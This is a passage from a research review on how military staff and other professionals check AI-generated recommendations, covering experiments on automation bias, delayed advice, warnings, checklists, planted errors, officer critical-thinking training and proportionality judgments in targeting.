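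The experiments closest to actual targeting appear in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the paper's abstract, which the security expert Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

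*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias and describe the result as algorithm aversion.

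This is the best evidence so far against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, and it comes from a large military sample using a realistic interface. However, it concerns whether people prefer one source to another, not whether they catch errors. Suppose soldiers approve 80 percent of the strikes that human officers propose and 70 percent of those that software proposes. They would count as averse to the algorithm, but if they couldn't tell its right proposals from its wrong ones, they would still approve 70 percent of the wrong ones.

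Likewise, if extra detail makes soldiers as willing to accept recommendations from a machine as from a human, whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on whether they had been rejecting good recommendations or bad ones. Experiments on explanations and other procedures need to measure how often people accept each kind.

The result is also hard to reconcile with reports that officers in Gaza approved names in about 20 seconds. People who know that researchers are studying their decisions may take more care than usual, which could explain some of the difference. If the reports are accurate, the officers may also have been responding to orders and workload more than to trust in the software. In that case, teaching individuals to be sceptical would not help much unless the orders and workload changed. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

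### Conditions that nobody has tested

No real lives were at stake in any of these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make participants feel the stakes and seem to have had some success, but they acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Real stakes might make people more careful, or more eager to share responsibility with a machine, and it's hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

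The experiments also don't test fatigue. The aircraft survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and the drone task had 12 rounds. Lushenko notes that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. An operator who is nine hours into a night shift and reviewing the fortieth recommendation might check much less than a cadet reviewing the fourth aircraft.

Participants also worked alone, whereas a real recommendation passes through several people. An analyst may accept a doubtful label because a lawyer will look at it later, and the lawyer may assume that the analyst has already confirmed it. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, partly to find out what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. Tests of individuals could miss such an organisational failure.

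Two features of the experiments could make participants seem more alert than they would be at work. The advice was wrong much more often than a usable system's would be, and research suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Participants in both the aircraft and drone tasks also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using a system like Maven may see the yellow box as soon as the video appears and never form an independent opinion.

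The largest gap concerns errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these because participants could correct themselves only after receiving advice. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related "triage trap", in which AI narrows a commander's options before the commander realises there was a choice to make, as when someone only accepts or rejects the top three targets and does not ask about the fourth.

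An experiment on omission would not be hard to design. Researchers could give targeting staff a folder with an image showing a clinic that is missing from the no-strike list, have the software raise no alert, and count how many people notice the clinic.

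## Experiments on procedures that make people check machine advice

Researchers have tested several ways of making people check machine advice before they act on it. A useful test measures both how often people reject wrong advice and how often they still accept right advice. Most participants were online workers, students or doctors. Much of the evidence on accountability, second readers and checklists is older than modern AI.

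### Deciding first, waiting or asking

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and experts do it too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

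One remedy is to withhold the advice at first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 American online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

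| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Holding the advice back recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions, estimated from the averages, probably fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The three delaying designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best. Participants over-relied on the AI least with the designs they liked and trusted least, and operators who dislike a delay may well look for a way around it.

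*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results when people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The software was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, 80 participants could ask for its answer, and they asked for about a quarter of the pairs. They tended to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall than when it was on screen from the start.

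In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs. The results below are per 1,000 decisions, 75 of which the software got wrong.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Advice at once | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the software | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong answer they had seen | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the software and saw no advice | – | 19 |
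| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. More worryingly, 28 of the software's 75 mistakes went uncorrected when people saw advice only after a disagreement, compared with 21 when they always saw it. A targeting unit that looked more closely only when its analyst and its software disagreed would have the same weakness.

Answering before seeing the machine's advice takes a little longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors consult a customised version of the language model GPT-4 either before or after working out a diagnosis. Doctors who worked alone first took 688 seconds per case, against 631 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

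Doctors who worked alone first and those who saw the model's opinion first had similar overall scores, 82 and 85 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group did about 9 points better. The model alone scored 87 percent and the researchers planted no errors, so its advice was mostly good. *From Tool to Teammate* therefore shows that doctors who decide first can benefit less from good advice, but it does not show how many errors deciding first would prevent.

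Doctors can fail to benefit from good advice even when no procedure encourages them to doubt it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76 percent with access to a language model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

### Explanations, warnings and traffic lights

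Explanations are meant to help people see where a machine's reasoning went wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each one and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easier. A link to the dated satellite image behind a label would save an operator some work, whereas a paragraph on why the building resembles a munitions store would probably just add reading.

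Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, watched 38 intensive-care doctors use AI explanations in a mock hospital ward. Each doctor examined six simulated patients, chose drug doses and then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Eye-tracking of 19 of them showed that they looked more at the recommendation when it was unsafe, but did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor.

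These doctors caught most of the dangerous advice but also rejected some safe advice. At the same rates, operators checking 1,000 targeting recommendations, 50 of them wrong, would stop about 42 wrong ones and 276 right ones. They might well catch fewer of the wrong ones, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure.

Simple warnings have worked surprisingly well when the advice comes from language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 American online workers difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. The figures below cover cases where the advice differed from the first answer.

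| What participants saw | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice, but not on a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar. Its effect might also wear off, since people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Leaving out the final answer made people significantly more resistant to bad advice on both tasks, but also significantly slower. On the jar task, it also made them less likely to move towards good advice at all.

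Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose an operator disagrees with a system 100 times, and the system is wrong in 10 of those cases. At the rates in the table, leaving out the system's answer would lead the operator to keep a correct judgment in about two more cases and reject good advice in about seven more. The second figure is uncertain because the loss of good advice on the logic questions was not statistically significant.

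Two trials with doctors in Pakistan used planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 2025. They could consult ChatGPT's advice if they wished, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

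Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors could consult advice with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

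This is a promising result for something that takes a second to read, but it may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers inserted the errors into one model's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Several models are more likely to share errors that occur naturally.

### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for its weak points beforehand. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how careless people can be with a machine's advice. In a simulated flying task, 40 students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and 40 had only their gauges and map. The researchers told the first group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. On average, these students still followed 3.9 of the aid's 6 wrong instructions. They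 also missed 2.4 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid.

That second result measures errors of omission, which the aircraft-recognition experiment with West Point cadets could not measure. But the aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a similar task. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce it. An army that questions operators about their backlog but never about their reasons could therefore get faster work without more checking.

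The effect was harder to find in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposed accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots feel more responsible to begin with. Officers, like pilots, already know that lives depend on their work, so naming a responsible commander, as the HALO Act would, may do little to improve checking.

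Many researchers who study judgment prefer to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results, because pressure over results can make people anxious and more attached to earlier choices. Under this approach, an operator would explain which evidence supported the label and what would have changed the recommendation. Writing and reviewing those reasons takes time. None of these experiments establishes how much good advice accountable operators would reject.

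### Arguing the opposite case

Asking people to imagine being wrong reduces bias more than asking them to be fair. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty read research about it. Students told to be unbiased still favoured studies that supported their side, but those told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite were much less biased.

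There is less evidence than it seems that having to consider why AI advice might be wrong makes people rely on it less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with this finding, but none of their three designs asked people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate version called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each and favours the one with the least evidence against it. In an experiment published in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. The trained analysts skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

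In a related analysis, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found a more effective aid. They adjusted analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging takes almost no time once several people have written down their estimates. For an operator working alone, writing one sentence on the best innocent explanation seems more promising than filling in a large matrix, but nobody appears to have tested this on targeting staff.

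Arguments from someone else can also fail to change minds. In the mock hospital ward, an experimenter playing a nurse used a script to challenge doctors' decisions after some of the unsafe recommendations, and doctors changed their dose only 5 percent of the time. Most had already rejected the unsafe advice, so they were usually right not to change it. But a red team with a sound objection could meet the same resistance.

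### A second reader

A second person can catch what the first one missed if they form a separate opinion. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a British trial published in 2008, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, while one reader helped by detection software found 198. The two readers also called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 3.4 percent against 3.9 percent. Software therefore replaced one reader with little loss, but the trial did not test whether a second reader catches mistakes that software causes.

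Skitka's research group had students do the flying task alone or in two-person crews. The crews followed the aid's wrong instructions and missed events it didn't announce about as often as people working alone. Both crew members watched the same aid, much like two officers looking at one Maven screen.

AI models can also fail to assess a case independently. In a diagnosis trial, Everett and colleagues instructed a model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis still favoured that answer. Withholding an opinion from a reviewer, human or machine, is more reliable than telling the reviewer to ignore it.

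A full second reading also has the costs of any second check, in labour and in lost valid targets.

### Checklists

Checklists guard against forgetting. The first international trial of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, covered eight hospitals in eight cities. Surgical teams paused at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 percent.

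In 2014 the same journal published a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pressed all hospitals to adopt a checklist. Adjusted death rates fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, compared with fewer than 8,000 in the first trial.

Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed to the first result. Ontario's hospitals also started with lower death rates, so they had less room to improve. For an army, the most worrying explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the list in more than 90 percent of operations, but that figure did not show whether anyone had paused.

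A checklist takes only a few minutes and, unlike a general warning, gives people no particular reason to distrust good advice. It works best for facts that someone can look up, such as the age of an image. A date that the operator has to type in would be harder to fake than a tick in a box labelled "image current", and software could check the date against the file.

### Planted errors

Many airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the item was fictional. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback. Experiments with planted letters in search displays support the idea, but there is little public evidence that it helps airport screeners find real weapons, partly because real bombs are so rare.

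Planted errors can also measure how many errors people catch, which is how the trials in Pakistan used them. Suppose a unit adds 20 false recommendations to its 1,000 a day, one for each operator. Checking them would take about 2 percent more time. After 30 days, the unit would have 600 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 60 percent with a margin of about 4 points either way. Each operator would have only 30 results, giving a margin of about 18 points, so the unit could detect that its review was failing long before it could fairly single out one person.

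Operators might respond by rejecting more recommendations of every kind, so the unit would also have to plant some well-supported targets and count how many the operators rejected.

### Does time pressure increase reliance?

Hurried people might rely on a machine's advice because checking it takes effort, or ignore it because reading it takes time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then estimated again two weeks later with AI predictions on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

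The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at a clinically important threshold, it caused slightly more wrong decisions than it corrected. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7 percent) moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after a wrong prediction, while 29 moved the other way after a right prediction.

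Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition, but their average error was 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Across all estimates, the experts also moved further towards the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This general shift was statistically significant, but the comparison of harmful switches rests on few cases.

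Other findings conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 experiment in which they relied on it less. They also cite research in which a time limit strengthened anchoring on AI predictions of students' performance, and a study of price judgments in which time pressure did not affect anchoring.

These results may be compatible. Time pressure makes people more likely to accept advice that they can adopt at a glance but would need a minute to check. It makes them more likely to ignore advice that arrives late or takes effort to read when they already have an opinion. An AI target recommendation usually resembles the first case, because the label is already on the screen and the evidence against it is somewhere else. It is therefore safer to plan a review on the assumption that time pressure increases reliance,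 although a 10-second countdown doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a backlog of 500 targets.

### What carries over to targeting

Doctors and baggage screeners often find out later whether they were right, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and a guard can open a suspicious bag. Targeting staff will get such feedback rarely and selectively. After a strike, the building may be rubble in territory that the attacker cannot enter, and if an operator rejects a target, nobody may ever find out what it was. Planted cases have known answers, so they could supply some of the missing feedback.

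Deciding first is also harder to arrange in targeting. A doctor has a patient to diagnose with or without software, but an operator may have no reason to look at a warehouse until the system flags it, and the flag is itself a strong hint that the warehouse is a target. A unit could avoid this by giving an analyst the raw image without the label, mixed with images of similar buildings that the system had not flagged. The analyst would then have to judge which buildings were targets, and might also notice a target or a clinic that the software had missed.

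If operators viewed one unflagged image for every recommended target and spent two minutes on each image, flagged or unflagged, 1,000 recommendations a day would take 67 hours. That is more than a quarter of the 240 hours that 20 operators work in 12-hour shifts. The unit could reserve this check for buildings and other deliberate targets, where an hour's delay usually does little harm. For a launcher that is about to fire, operators may have time only for a short checklist and a look at live video.

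## Studies of training officers to question their own assessments

Even when a protocol requires operators to look for an innocent explanation, those who have never practised this may write down the first one that comes to mind and move on. In the 1990s researchers at Cognitive Technologies, an American company, designed and tested training in this skill for US Navy and Army officers. Most of the evidence on whether officers can learn it comes from their work.

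### The STEP method

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training for officers in a warship's combat information centre, who may have only minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Failing to fire on a hostile aircraft can be fatal, and so can firing on a harmless one. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and its missiles killed 37 of them. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

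The researchers based the training on interviews with officers about nine real incidents. Less experienced officers tended to judge a contact by its speed, altitude, distance and heading. More experienced ones also asked why the country would attack now, why it would choose this ship and this type of aircraft, and how the pilot could have found the ship.

STEP stands for story, test, evaluate and plan. One of the incidents involved an aircraft that approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran. It was flying low and slowly, its radar was off, and it did not respond to electronic requests for identification.

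The officer responsible for air defence suspected that an aircraft was going to attack the ship. In STEP terms, he built a story around that assessment, covering what must already have happened if it was true and what should happen next. He then tested the story against the facts. Most of them fitted, but the aircraft was flying more slowly than an attacker normally would, so he looked for possible reasons. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but he was holding a straight course instead of flying a search pattern. He might already know where the ship was, but he wasn't heading directly for it. He might be searching electronically, but his radar was silent. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind.

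The officer found that explanation implausible. A friendly pilot, however, might have switched off his transponder near Iran and forgotten to switch it back on. The officer held his fire but planned for the possibility that he was wrong, and warned the aircraft by pointing the ship's fire-control radar at it. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder, which identified him as friendly.

To help officers find such explanations, the trainers use a "crystal ball". The officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown his conclusion to be false, although everything he observed is true, and has to explain how that could be. The crystal ball then rules out his explanation, and he has to find another. In the warehouse example, it would show that the building holds no munitions, despite the system's label. The operator might suggest, in turn, that the building is a medical wholesaler,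 that it was a munitions store that has since moved, or that the database entry is for the wrong building, each of which he can check.

The method is risky because an officer can also explain away evidence that should change his mind. Cohen and colleagues compare each such explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. This safeguard works if the officer notices that his explanations are becoming strained. A language model could supply a fluent explanation for every awkward fact, and an operator who relied on it might never notice how many untested assumptions had accumulated. Writing the assumptions down and counting them would be safer.

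Questioning an assessment takes time, so officers first apply what Freeman and Cohen, in *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment*, call the quick test. They ask whether there is time before they have to commit themselves, whether a mistake would have serious consequences, and whether there is reason to doubt their first judgment. If any answer is no, they act on that judgment. Experienced officers were better at finding time. They asked at what range this enemy had actually fired before and what the pilot would have to do before firing, instead of getting ready to shoot as soon as the ship came within the official range of the enemy's weapons.

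The quick test makes sense for a ship that a missile could hit within minutes. It is less suitable for a proposed strike on a warehouse, where a lack of time to check is usually a reason to wait. Its last question also works poorly when the first judgment comes from software, because a tidy recommendation with a high score gives an operator little reason for doubt, even if it is based on a 14-month-old image. An army that adopted the test for targeting could drop that question and treat every strike near civilians as worth checking.

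### Two experiments with naval training

Cohen and colleagues tested the training at two Navy schools. In Newport, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others took psychological tests, heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed problems in their jobs. In Monterey, 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, received four hours of training with a simulator, with no control group.

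Before and after the training, the officers followed a simulated scenario that stopped three times. At each stop they judged the intent of one contact, gave alternatives, listed evidence against a particular assessment and said what they would do.

| | Newport, untrained | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence listed per stop | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
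| Alternative assessments given per stop | 3.3 | 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Agreed with the expert, in the scenario where training helped | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

Trained officers in Newport were also more likely to plan for the possibility that they were wrong. At an average stop, 13 percent made such a plan, compared with 6 percent of the control group.

Each of the accuracy figures comes from only one of two scenarios, and training made no difference in the other. The Newport comparison includes about 30 officers, roughly 10 of them controls, because only half of the group took that scenario after the training. In Monterey, the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three stops.

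"Accurate" also meant agreeing with one retired naval officer, who had written the scenarios. In the Newport scenario, a contact was either on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack, and the retired officer favoured offering to help. Trainees would have scored well there if the training had merely made them slower to call a contact hostile. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often trained officers mistook real attackers for harmless aircraft, the error that proved so damaging to the Stark.

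The better-supported finding is that trained officers at both schools listed more evidence against an assessment. The researchers explicitly asked for that evidence in the test so that untrained officers would also know what to do. The experiments therefore measured what officers can do when asked, but an operator working through 50 recommendations may not be asked. A protocol that puts the question on the form would come closer to the conditions in which the training worked.

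### What the Army test found about confidence

Officers trained to doubt their assessments did not become indecisive in the Navy experiments, as a commander might worry they would. The gap in confidence between an officer's preferred assessment and the runner-up grew slightly after training, but neither increase was statistically significant by the usual standard.

*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) looked at the same question in the Army. It analysed results from 29 officers at Fort Lewis, who had 90 minutes of training, and 8 controls at Fort Riley, who practised making assessments and took psychological tests. The training covered the crystal ball and ways of handling conflicting evidence, but not the quick test.

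The officers read about the invasion of a fictional island. Each problem included an assessment, for example that the islanders would support an American landing. The officers wrote down what was good or bad about the reasoning and rated their agreement with the assessment from 1 to 5. They then read new information and rated their agreement again.

Trained officers gave 2.3 arguments per question, compared with 1.6 for the controls, and experts rated their arguments 14 percent better. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the report's summary says the training produced more accurate arguments. Irrelevant arguments did make up a smaller share of the trained officers' total, at 25 percent compared with 39 percent for the controls.

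Trained officers were significantly more accurate, judged by closeness to a retired general's ratings, on two of eight problems. If the training had no effect and the problems were independent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of finding at least two significant differences. Each comparison also included only four controls.

The report concludes that training did not reduce confidence, measured as a rating's distance from the neutral midpoint. That was true on average, but the study had so few controls that it could easily have missed a real fall. On the problem about the islanders, trained officers were 51 percent less confident than the controls.

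This was also one of the two problems on which the trained officers were more accurate. Their ratings were 0.70 points closer to the midpoint, labelled "don't know", and 0.70 points closer to the general's answer, evidently because the general had chosen the midpoint himself. Lower confidence and higher accuracy were therefore the same result. The result still favours the training, which made officers less sure where an expert thought nobody should be sure, and the general had predicted that this problem would show the greatest benefit. But it doesn't support the claim that training improves judgment without lowering confidence.

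On the other problem, the general strongly agreed with the assessment, and the trained officers agreed with it more than the controls did. This suggests that the officers hadn't simply become more negative. An operator who had learned only to distrust recommendations would have agreed less than the controls.

All these results come from the people who designed the training, and the final tests took place within hours or days of it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that officers might forget the methods before they needed them. Most officers liked the course, and 26 of the 29 thought it might be useful in the field, but several found the part on conflicting evidence too complicated. The crystal ball method was more popular because it was quick and easy, which matters for operators on a night shift.

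### The Army's web-based course

The Army later paid for an online course that officers could take at their own pace. Fischer, Spiker and Riedel (2009) describe the research behind it in *Critical Thinking Training for Army Officers*. They asked 18 officers at Fort Hood where colleagues' thinking went wrong in battle command. A common complaint was "fighting the plan", meaning that staff ignored new evidence or interpreted it to fit their existing plan. The course covered eight skills, including challenging one's own bias, taking other people's perspectives and deciding when more information is worth gathering.

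In a preliminary experiment by Fischer and colleagues, 26 students were more likely to think critically about written material when it was conflicting, disordered or uncertain, but not when it had more substance. The study was small and the students were reading about research, but the result suggests a problem with polished AI output. If software merges an old image and a doubtful database entry into one clean summary, it removes the inconsistencies that might have made an operator stop. The researchers suggest that information systems should highlight inconsistent content. A targeting screen could show that a building is listed as a depot in the database but as a school on a public map.

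A short account of the course's results, *validation of the model*, appears in a training company's manual and seems to draw on Harris and Spiker's *Critical Thinking Skills for Intelligence Analysis* (2012). Officers who took the course made significantly fewer unjustified inferences than controls. They still drew conclusions but pointed to the supporting information. The account omits sample and effect sizes, and Spiker helped to develop the course, so this is weaker evidence than the Navy experiments.

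The skill of separating observation from inference is highly relevant to AI targeting. The drone footage of the warehouse showed soldiers unloading long crates. The claim that the crates held munitions was an inference, and so was the system's label. An operator who records observations and inferences separately in the file makes it much easier for a lawyer or commander to see what the case for a strike is based on.

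### Training in the law of war

An operator who doubts a target also needs to know what the law requires in case of doubt and be willing to follow it. Armies teach the law of war partly for this reason, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must include it in military instruction. There is much less evidence about the effects of this teaching.

The ICRC has published two large studies of why fighters respect or break the rules of war. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, drew on surveys and interviews with fighters from several conflicts. Most accepted humanitarian principles but did not reliably act on them. They conformed to their group, obeyed orders and justified violations by pointing, for example, to the enemy's own crimes. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that armies should rely on training, strict orders and effective sanctions, and treat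 the law as rules rather than a moral appeal.

*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), by Terry and McQuinn, partly reversed that advice. The study covered the Australian and Philippine armies as well as armed groups in other countries. It found that teaching the law together with the values behind it influences behaviour more than teaching the law alone. Soldiers who see restraint as part of their identity have a reason to show it even when unsupervised. The study also recommended testing soldiers under stress to check whether they have absorbed the rules, because classroom tests measure only whether they remember them.

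The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found that a soldier's unit and superiors matter a great deal. A course is therefore unlikely to achieve much if commanders reward the opposite of what it teaches. For example, an operator might be taught to presume that a doubtful building is civilian, but then be pressed by commanders to produce more targets.

A 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Warner and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. It examined ethics training for an American infantry brigade midway through a 15-month deployment to Iraq. Leaders showed film scenes and discussed them with their soldiers. The researchers gave anonymous surveys to 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it.

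| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The changes are large, and the three-month interval is much longer than those in the critical-thinking experiments. But the brigade had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had just been through the discussions knew which answers their leaders wanted. The amount and intensity of combat were the strongest predictor of misconduct, so changes in the fighting could also have affected the results.

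The study also concerns a different kind of failure, since a soldier who smashes up a house usually knows it is a house. An operator who approves a strike on a clinic because a database lists it as a depot may mean well and know the law well. Legal training would help him mainly by reminding him of the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt and the duty to verify. He still has to notice a reason for doubt, which is what STEP is meant to teach. Combining the two would make sense. For instance, an exercise could give officers a case in which a school has replaced a barracks, and test whether they ask for a newer image as well as whether they can state the rule.

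### Training people to work with an AI adviser

The officers in the Navy and Army experiments questioned their own assessments in a written problem, and none had an AI system recommending a target. Cohen and colleagues mention a version of the training that taught helicopter crews to monitor a decision aid's reliability and to decide how closely to check it based on how much they trusted it, what was at stake and how much time they had, but they report no results for that version.

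In an older study of automation, Skitka's research group compared two-person crews with people working alone and taught some participants about automation bias. The training reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed because the automated aid did not flag them. If the same holds in targeting, a course on automation bias might help an operator to reject a mislabelled warehouse, but not to notice a clinic that the software never marked.

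Experiencing a computer's mistakes may be better training than hearing about them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some checks were still incomplete. Instructors could easily give officers this experience by mixing a few convincing but wrong recommendations with good ones in every practice session.

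General lessons about AI seem less promising. Planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their AI training. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. Knowledge of AI did not protect the cadets and civilians who identified aircraft either.

It is unclear whether any armed force has published an evaluation of AI training for targeting staff in 2025 or 2026. A useful evaluation would randomly assign staff to the course or to other training, show them both right and wrong recommendations, and count how many of each they accepted. Someone other than the course's developers should run it and repeat the test several months later. Attendance records and surveys in which operators say they feel more confident would not be enough.

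Evaluators would need only about 150 answers to wrong recommendations from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent in the share of errors caught. If every operator saw ten wrong recommendations, that would take 15 operators per group, or perhaps 30 because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A unit that already plants errors in its daily work could compare trained and untrained operators for months after the training with little extra work.

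## Studies of how people judge proportionality

Reviewers can establish that a warehouse holds munitions and that a night strike would probably cause three civilian casualties. Someone then has to decide whether that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A protocol can settle this only if people given the same facts reach roughly the same answer. In experiments, they do so mainly in extreme cases.

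### How many deaths would justify a strike

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 70 percent of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry, and 62 percent of the officers had combat experience.

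Participants read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. After two weeks of heavy losses, it had one day to bomb the invader's military headquarters, which would bring considerable strategic value. In a second scenario, the target was a small air base, one of three the invader was using. Both targets were next to crowded residential areas, and the researchers told participants that no less harmful attack would bring the same advantage.

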